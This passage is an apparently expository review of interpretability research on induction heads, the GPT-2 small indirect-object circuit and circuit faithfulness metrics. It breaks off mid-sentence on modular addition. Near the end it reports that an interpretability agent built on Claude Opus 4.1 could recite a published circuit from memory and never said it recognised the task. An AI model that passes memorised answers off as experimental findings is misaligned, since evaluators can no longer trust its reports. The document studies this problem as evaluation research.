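The mechanism seemed much more secure than the claim about in-context learning. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a partial replication in two-layer models. He replaced the attention of particular heads with idealised patterns and compared the resulting damage with the damage from ablating each head. An exact previous-token pattern avoided 99% of the ablation damage. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to exact A B ... A matches, or otherwise to the first token, avoided about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%.

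Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a stricter test, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a story is correct. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies it to a model with two layers, eight heads per layer and no neurons. The researchers found two induction heads and one previous-token head by looking at attention patterns. They then selected tokens after which induction tends to be useful.

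On these tokens the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The researchers used this difference as their scale:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The first hypothesis was the standard story, in which an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their position, and its key depends only on the previous-token head. Every other input to the induction heads came from the other text. This recovered 35%.

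| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

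The standard story was weakest in its account of the query. Several first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token and change how the model represents it, and the induction heads rely on that changed representation. The fourth hypothesis recovered the most, but it did so by explaining less, because a head left untouched is not explained. The researchers preferred the last hypothesis, which recovered five percentage points less but explains more of what the heads do.

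Some of the people behind the 2022 paper, when asked how much the standard story would recover, had roughly guessed the low first figure. So specialists already treated the story as shorthand, but a reader of its three steps couldn't have known that. The final 86% also needs some caution, because the Redwood researchers revised their hypotheses by watching this same score, and their last hypothesis identifies which information matters without fully specifying what the heads compute from it. Another Redwood group, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), also refined the explanation of induction heads in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, by testing which paths through a network carry the behaviour.

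### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova provided the ablations that the original case lacked, measuring few-shot accuracy directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt labelled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Accuracy fell to 59.7% when the researchers replaced the output of the top 1% of induction heads, about ten heads, with its average. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. At 3%, accuracy was 51.5% with induction heads ablated, close to the chance level of about 50%, and 79.7% with random heads ablated.

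On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. A hate-speech task was an exception, with no clear difference between the two.

They also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention expected of induction, from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. In the letter task, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads. This is better evidence of the heads' role than ablation alone, but it does not show that they match identical tokens. In these prompts a label follows every colon, so the block stops the final colon from attending to any earlier label. It would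 therefore also disrupt any head that picks out the right label by a more abstract comparison.

Yin and Steinhardt tested a rival class, function vector heads. Earlier researchers had found that the average output of certain heads carries a compact representation of the task in the prompt, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this representation to the model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced one head's output with its average over correctly labelled prompts:

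function vector score = model's output for the right answer with the replacement − the same output without it

In a study of 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of attention heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven models. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were around the same percentiles for function vector score.

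Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's result. The researchers then repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still hurt accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

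The result reversed when the measure was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more, though less so as the models grew. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper therefore came from using one term for two abilities.

The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because the function vector score picks heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score picks them by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to select and to test the heads, but a method that selects for few-shot effects would still be expected to find heads that matter for few-shot tasks. Protecting the heads that score highly on both measures also limits what the experiment can show, since those heads are still induction heads by definition. The experiment shows that a high induction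 score is not enough to make a head important for few-shot learning in these larger models, but it leaves open how far the important heads rely on induction.

### Training a model to have more induction heads

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, encouraging them during training might improve it. Sabry and Belz tried this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. Snippets preceded about half of the training examples at the start, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets with the second copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers averaged results over three random seeds.

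At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the models trained on snippets, but at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger peaks. Training on snippets did not consistently improve performance on standard benchmarks. On 19 small tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest natural-text model did best.

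The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The table gives the change in average accuracy on the small tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copy snippets: induction heads removed | Copy snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
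| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text models depended more on their induction heads, even at sizes where the snippets had made induction appear earlier. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can emerge without becoming necessary for the behaviour. Perhaps the snippets created several heads that could stand in for one another. The results are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its accuracy by 17%. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the experiment didn't exclude function vector heads from removal, so we can't tell whether the damage came from losing induction. The experiment does show that we can't infer how much a model needs a head from its high induction score.

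### From a few heads to populations

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of few-shot learning so far. Its prompts contain up to twelve sentences, each with one of two arbitrary labels, and the model has to label another sentence. For example, a complaint about a restaurant might be labelled "bar" and a pleasant evening "foo". The main model was Qwen3-4B, with checks in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

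In their story, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads compare its class with those stored at the labels and copy the matching labels. Readers are in effect induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. The "gate" is a direction in activation space that signals whether any label has appeared twice. Without that signal, readers attend mostly to the first position in the prompt and copy nothing useful. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise tend to predict.

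The evidence for the writers and readers covers their connections as well as their effects. Gao and Gao scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Transferring only the changed keys at the label positions, in the readers' layers, reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop. When they exchanged the two labels, the values carried the effect. Substituting a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to store a sentence's class and its label at the same position and use them in different parts of the attention calculation, which is consistent with the story.

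The reading is spread across many heads. Removing twenty readers reduced the margin by 0.74 nats on fresh prompts, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so an answer of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But this can't be the full explanation, because amplifying three readers did not make up for removing the other seventeen.

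They therefore report populations of heads instead of a minimal circuit. To test whether the named heads are sufficient, they replaced the output of all other heads at the final position. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, while a random set of similar size kept almost none. The researchers later added 110 heads found using labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". The resulting 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total, did better than the intact model, raising the margin on one kind of label from 0.55 nats to about 1.44.

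Gao and Gao treat the larger set as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is fair if the question is whether the named heads can do the task. But a faithful set should match the full model's performance, and this one exceeds it because many of the heads left out oppose the answer. The test also left every earlier position intact, so it checked only the last part of the process. The result depended heavily on what replaced the outputs of the omitted heads. When the researchers used average outputs from natural text instead of from similar prompts, their original set of heads did no better than a random set.

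The clearest evidence that labels based on scores can mislead comes from Llama-3.2-3B. The 16 heads with the highest induction scores in that model kept the readers' attention on the first position, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat. These heads pass the usual test for an induction head, yet they hinder the in-context learning that induction heads are known for explaining.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might match similar items as well as identical ones, and the readers fit this suggestion quite well. The 2022 claim therefore looks stronger if "induction head" means any head that finds a match and copies what followed, and much weaker if it means the heads that rank highest on random tokens. Gao and Gao did not compare their readers directly with function vector heads, so it is unclear how far the two classes overlap.

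### Catalogues of head types

Researchers have named many other kinds of head, including "name mover" heads from a single sentence task, whose membership they dispute. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, collected this work in a survey and arranged it in four stages:

- **Knowledge recalling:** retrieving what the model learned in training.
- **In-context identification:** picking out the structure, grammar and meaning of the prompt.
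- **Latent reasoning:** combining this information to reach a conclusion.
- **Expression preparation:** turning the conclusion into output.

The stages can occur in any order and can repeat. Zheng and colleagues derived them from models of human problem-solving, including ACT-R, a theory from cognitive psychology with separate modules for perception, memory and action.

The four stages are a convenient way to arrange a literature but a weak basis for classifying heads. They were taken from theories about people rather than from measurements of heads, and they are broad enough to fit almost any head. An induction head identifies a match in the prompt, draws a simple inference from it and raises the logit of a particular word, so a case could be made for placing it in three of the four stages. The word "induction" is also borrowed from human reasoning. Olsson and colleagues explain that it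 refers to inferring from one case of A followed by B that B will follow A again. The name is a fair description of the copying rule, but it misleads readers if they take it to mean that the head does whatever people do when they generalise.

The classes also don't cover every head. Yin and Steinhardt describe a long tail of heads that score low for both induction and function vectors. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads from the upper part of Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, and for 271 of them the removal changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. This leaves most of those heads without a label, though a head may matter for some other task or only together with others. Olsson and colleagues also list heads that don't fit. In one six-layer model, removing a head that was not an induction head largely undid the changes the model went through when induction heads formed. In another, removing one induction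 head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the rest.

Attention heads don't always fit a single class. One head that translated between languages was also an induction head, and in a two-layer model tested with causal scrubbing, the previous-token head sometimes attended to tokens other than the previous one. Giving each head several scores and reporting which of them predict its effect on a task would be more accurate, but labels are much easier to remember, which is probably why they persist.

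### Whether a head keeps its role

A head's role can change during training, so a label assigned at one checkpoint may be wrong at a later one. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction, and they suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. The heads may instead have taken on extra functions, which diluted their attention on the random-token test.

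Comparing separate training runs is harder because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Retraining a model from a different random start could put the same function in head 3 instead of head 11. Researchers can more sensibly check whether each run produces the same classes of heads, at similar depths and with similar effects. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the text in the same order, so their results can't show how much varies by chance. Sabry and Belz used three seeds but reported averages.

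Gao and Gao did compare seeds, in a model with four layers of eight heads each that they trained from scratch on an artificial version of the labelling task. Reader heads appeared in the last layer in all six runs, but the gate appeared in none. They suspected this was because copying a label had always been correct, so they changed the training text to make copying correct only if a label had already been repeated. The model learned the new task in four of five runs and developed a gate in all four. The gate's effects still varied between runs. Steering towards "a label has repeated" strongly changed the answers in some runs, while steering the opposite way did so in others.

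In larger models the overall organisation also seems more stable than the individual heads. All three of Gao and Gao's models have readers, but two heads account for 40% of Qwen3-4B's identification of the new sentence's class, while in the other two models this task is spread over many heads. Unexpectedly, though, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which have the same number of layers, share their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes, at the same layer and head numbers. This is very unlikely to be chance, but Gao and Gao could not tell whether the cause was how the models were initialised, the order of the training data or something about the task.

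## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

The "name mover" heads mentioned above were identified in a study of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Their story became a standard example, so other researchers have tested it in many ways.

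Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They proposed that the circuit carries out a simple algorithm:

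1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### Tracing the answer back from the output

To find the heads, the researchers used path patching, which measures how much one component affects the answer through its direct connection to another. For each sentence they made a second one with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to", which has no obvious answer. To test the connection from head A to head B, they

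1. ran the model on both sentences and stored the activations;
2. ran the original sentence again with A's output from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original output, and recorded what B would now receive;
3. ran the original sentence once more, gave B the recorded input and let everything after B respond normally.

If the logit difference falls, the connection from A to B matters. Freezing the other heads prevents A from influencing B through a third head.

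The researchers began at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero), raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". These heads attend mostly to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. Because that name was among the five highest-ranked tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head, they called these heads "name movers".

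The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four heads that attend from the last word to the second "John". When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", so they called the four heads S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence. They then patched into the values of those heads and found the early parts of the circuit.

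| Class | Heads | Proposed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the identity of the first "John" to the next word, "and" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "and", which also indicates where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
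| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". This role is unexpected because, in the previous section's account, induction heads would copy "and" as the likely next word. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the pointer works.

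### What the S-inhibition heads transmit

The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers away from "John" by transmitting the name itself or its position. To separate the two, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one signal was reversed or replaced and the other was not. The results were close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

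Each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it is reversed. The name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16. The position seems to be relative, because adding words to the start of the sentence changed almost nothing.

Most of the position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads with a false position caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them with different names at the same positions caused less than 8% of it.

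These results are direct evidence about the heads' roles, but the evidence for the early part of the story is weaker. Wang and colleagues skipped several checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The story also leaves out the neurons, although the model can't do the task when all the neuron layers after the first are removed.

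### Backup heads

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads in the last layers had started to do the same job. Excluding heads that belonged to another class, they picked the eight with the largest effects, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

These backup heads have little in common apart from that effect. In the intact model, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

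Backup heads make ablation results hard to interpret. Someone who removed the name movers and saw a 5% drop might conclude that these heads hardly matter, although they have the largest direct effect in the intact model. Someone who then studied the ablated model would find a different mechanism from the one that normally operates.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference of a network, M the full model and C the circuit. To run C, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences.

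A circuit is *faithful* if it performs like the full model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either can do the job. An explanation that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful. If we remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, however, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works. The test is therefore to remove the same set of heads K from both:

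incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit is complete, the gap between its logit difference and the full model's should stay small whichever set of heads K is removed from both. There are too many sets to try them all, so the researchers removed randomly sampled sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

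A circuit is *minimal* if it has no idle parts. For each head v there should be some set K such that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone:

minimality = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the normal logit difference.

Faithfulness was a poor guide to which explanation was better. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but a deliberate search for sets that exposed incompleteness found similarly large failures in both circuits.

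### Stricter tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built from a known program, so the correct circuits were known. The others were the indirect object circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit for completing Python documentation and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

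- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a path added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
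|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a program (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test does little to discredit the circuit, because a circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails however small the gap is, and Wang and colleagues had already reported a 13% shortfall. The independence result matters more because it means that heads or neurons outside the circuit still carry information about the task, which agrees with the failures of completeness.

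The induction and documentation circuits also had an advantage, since they come from very small transformers. The indirect object circuit did well on looser tests, where it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. However, Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, so the circuit is a real approximation but not a minimal one.

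### Sentences with both names repeated

The three-step algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, because discarding repeated names then leaves none. This is easy to test by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before "John gave". GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of the usual sentences and 0.4% of passages where the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues had predicted this weakness from the circuit, although they admit that someone could have found it without studying the circuit.

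But the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of cases, which the algorithm doesn't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on similar prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, and in a harder version they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives logit differences.

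| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with restored connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain because of how researchers run a circuit in isolation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a working connection to the duplicate token heads, and averages replace all the other connections. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so it always suppresses "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

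Keeping only that connection in effect built the right answer into the circuit. Nobody could have noticed this on ordinary sentences, because "John" is the only repeated name.

Nainani and colleagues then restored the connections from the repeated "Mary". Adding 10 connections to the original 110 brought the circuit to 77% of the model's performance on the first kind of prompt, and adding 20 brought it to 78% on the second. They also repeated the search with path patching and found that the same heads mattered, with no new name movers.

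The head classes therefore hold up better under this test than the algorithm does. The model has to choose between two repeated names, so it evidently does something other than discard every repeated name. How it chooses is still unclear, but previous token head 2.2, which responds mainly to whichever name came first, may be part of the explanation. The model also does better when "Mary" comes before "John".

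### How the score depends on the method

Any faithfulness score depends on what replaces the outputs of the parts outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues tried zeros and got noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output. They also rejected averages over their usual sentences, which always repeat a name, because those averages would still contain the information that some name is repeated. They instead used averages over sentences with three different names, which remove that information.

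Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the indirect object circuit when they replaced activations with ones from a similar prompt with different key words. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can greatly alter a circuit's score, so a figure such as 87% depends on the method as well as the circuit.

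The size of the circuit is just as flexible. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained one copy of GPT-2 small further on ordinary text and another with adversarial training, which makes the task harder through small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs. Both versions still preferred the right name in over 99% of sentences. Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance and kept the top k, replacing the rest with their values from a sentence with the names swapped. The faithfulness score had the same form as that of Arora and colleagues, with 1 meaning a perfect match with the full model. The table shows the smallest tested k that reached each target.

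| Target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, raising the faithfulness target from 85% to 95% increases the circuit from about 3% of the connections to about half of them. Which model has the smaller circuit also depends on the target. A better search might find smaller circuits, since ranking connections one at a time can miss good combinations. Still, it would be misleading to say that a small circuit "performs the task" without giving the target. Wang and colleagues reported 87% faithfulness, which is just where Elimadi's circuit sizes begin to increase, although the two measured faithfulness differently.

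### Patching a direction instead of a head

The tests so far replaced the outputs of whole heads or connections. Researchers sometimes patch a single direction in activation space instead, hoping to change only one property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can produce an illusion.

Imagine a layer with two activations. The first is 1 if John comes first in the sentence and −1 if Mary does, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on all these sentences. The network therefore doesn't use this layer to keep track of the order of the names. Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch only that direction, from a sentence where Mary comes first, (−1, 0), into one where John does, (1, 0):

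patched = original + (other · v − original · v) × v
= (1, 0) − √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2)
= (0, −1)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The second activation has moved from 0 to −1, which affects later layers and may change the answer. This makes it look as if the layer normally carries the order of the names to the output. Patching the whole layer would have given (−1, 0), which leaves the second activation at 0 and doesn't affect the answer. The direction v combines the first activation, which varies but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which could affect it but normally stays constant.

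Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in a layer of neurons considerably changed GPT-2 small's answers on the indirect object task, but patching the whole layer did not.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

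The example's arithmetic is correct, but it is still unclear how to tell an illusion from a sound explanation in a real network. Comparing the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole layer is a sensible check, but it isn't decisive, because patching a whole layer changes many properties at once and their effects can cancel out.

### Heads that changed their labels

The negative name movers were the oddest class in the original account because they lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues guessed that this limits the loss when the model makes a confident mistake. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gave a more general explanation of one of these heads, 10.7. If earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. In the example, the name movers in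 layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers it.

Copy suppression also helps explain the backup effect. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the negative heads became less negative, as we would expect if they had less to suppress. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from weaker suppression rather than from other heads taking over.

The label "copy suppression head" also fits other models better than "negative name mover". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found copy suppression heads in the Pythia family of language models, where they help with the task. By the time these heads act, the model already strongly favours both names, and the heads suppress the more frequent one, "John". The mechanism is the same as in GPT-2 small, but calling the heads negative name movers would have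 been wrong in Pythia.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, revised some of the other labels after scoring every head in GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. Of the four heads that Wang and colleagues had listed as induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 scored above 0.92. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 did not make the top ten, and Yamagiwa and colleagues dropped the label for both. They also replaced duplicate token head 0.10 with 0.5, which scored highest for attending to earlier copies of the same token.

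This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues had already called heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 "fuzzy" members of their classes. They included these heads for their influence on the S-inhibition heads. A head can play a part in this task without behaving like an induction head on random text. Conversely, head 5.1 has the highest induction score in the model but is not in the circuit. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 also have top-ten induction scores.

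Yamagiwa and colleagues also found some support for the story in the weights alone. They measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. S-inhibition head 8.10's overlaps with the queries of name mover 9.6 and two backup heads were among the largest they found for queries. The method uses no sentences or ablations, so the problems described above don't affect this evidence. However, it supports only part of the circuit, because the links from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads did not stand out.

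### The same organisation in other models

If the story described only an accident of one training run, it should not reappear elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues looked for it in Pythia models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. They first identified heads of each type, then measured how much each step of the story explains:

share explained = effect of ablating the named heads / effect of ablating all heads that could influence that step

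The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads act on the logits. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed.

Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance held up. As with the heads that do few-shot learning, the general organisation therefore seems more reliable than any list of head numbers. The persistence of that organisation is probably the best evidence that the story captures something about how language models do the task.

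This evidence has limits. The Pythia models share an architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues also searched for classes they already knew, so they could have missed a different way of dividing up the remaining effect. The smallest model they studied doesn't use duplicate token heads. When Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer attended to neither name.

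### A poor test for automated researchers

Language models can now run interpretability experiments, and a natural way to evaluate them is to see whether they rediscover published circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 by giving it the attention heads from known circuits and example prompts. The agent chose experiments, described each head's role and grouped similar heads. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. Across six tasks, the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

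However, Claude could recite the indirect object circuit without running any experiments. When asked what it knew, it listed heads by number and class, correctly naming all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads but adding two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The problem would have been easy to miss, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms.

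To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed until the noise level α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. At lower noise levels, it may have filled the gaps from memory, or enough of the real pattern may have survived. Either way, success on this circuit is weak evidence that an agent could explain an unfamiliar one.

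Another drawback of matching published labels is that the labels may be wrong. Tigges and colleagues classed head 2.6 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it copies, and used the average change as a distance between the heads. They scored a grouping by averaging, over all heads,

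(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is a head's average distance to the rest of its own class and b is its average distance to the nearest other class. The maximum is 1. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The human classes thus reflect real similarities between heads, although 0.21 is low enough that many heads must be nearly as close to another class as to their own.

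## Rival explanations of small networks trained on arithmetic

Networks trained on one arithmetic task are easier to check than a circuit in GPT-2 small. Many have a single layer, and researchers can run them on every possible question, whereas nobody can check a GPT-2 small circuit on every possible sentence. Because mathematicians understand the task completely, researchers also have a better idea in advance of which algorithm the network should contain. Even so, several groups have published different explanations of these networks.

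Most of this work uses modular addition. On a clock face, for example, the count starts again after 12, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used the numbers 0 to 58, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Their networks received two numbers, a and b, and gave a logit to every possible answer c. The researchers trained each network on 80% of the questions and kept it only if it answered all the others correctly.

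### The Clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues described the first algorithm in 2023, and Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock. During training, the network acquires a list of values for each number, called its embedding. In the directions where the embeddings vary most, they often lie on a circle:

embedding of a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 360° × k / p

Here p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30° further around than the one before.

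The Clock adds the two angles and finds the number at the resulting position. The network has only the coordinates, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

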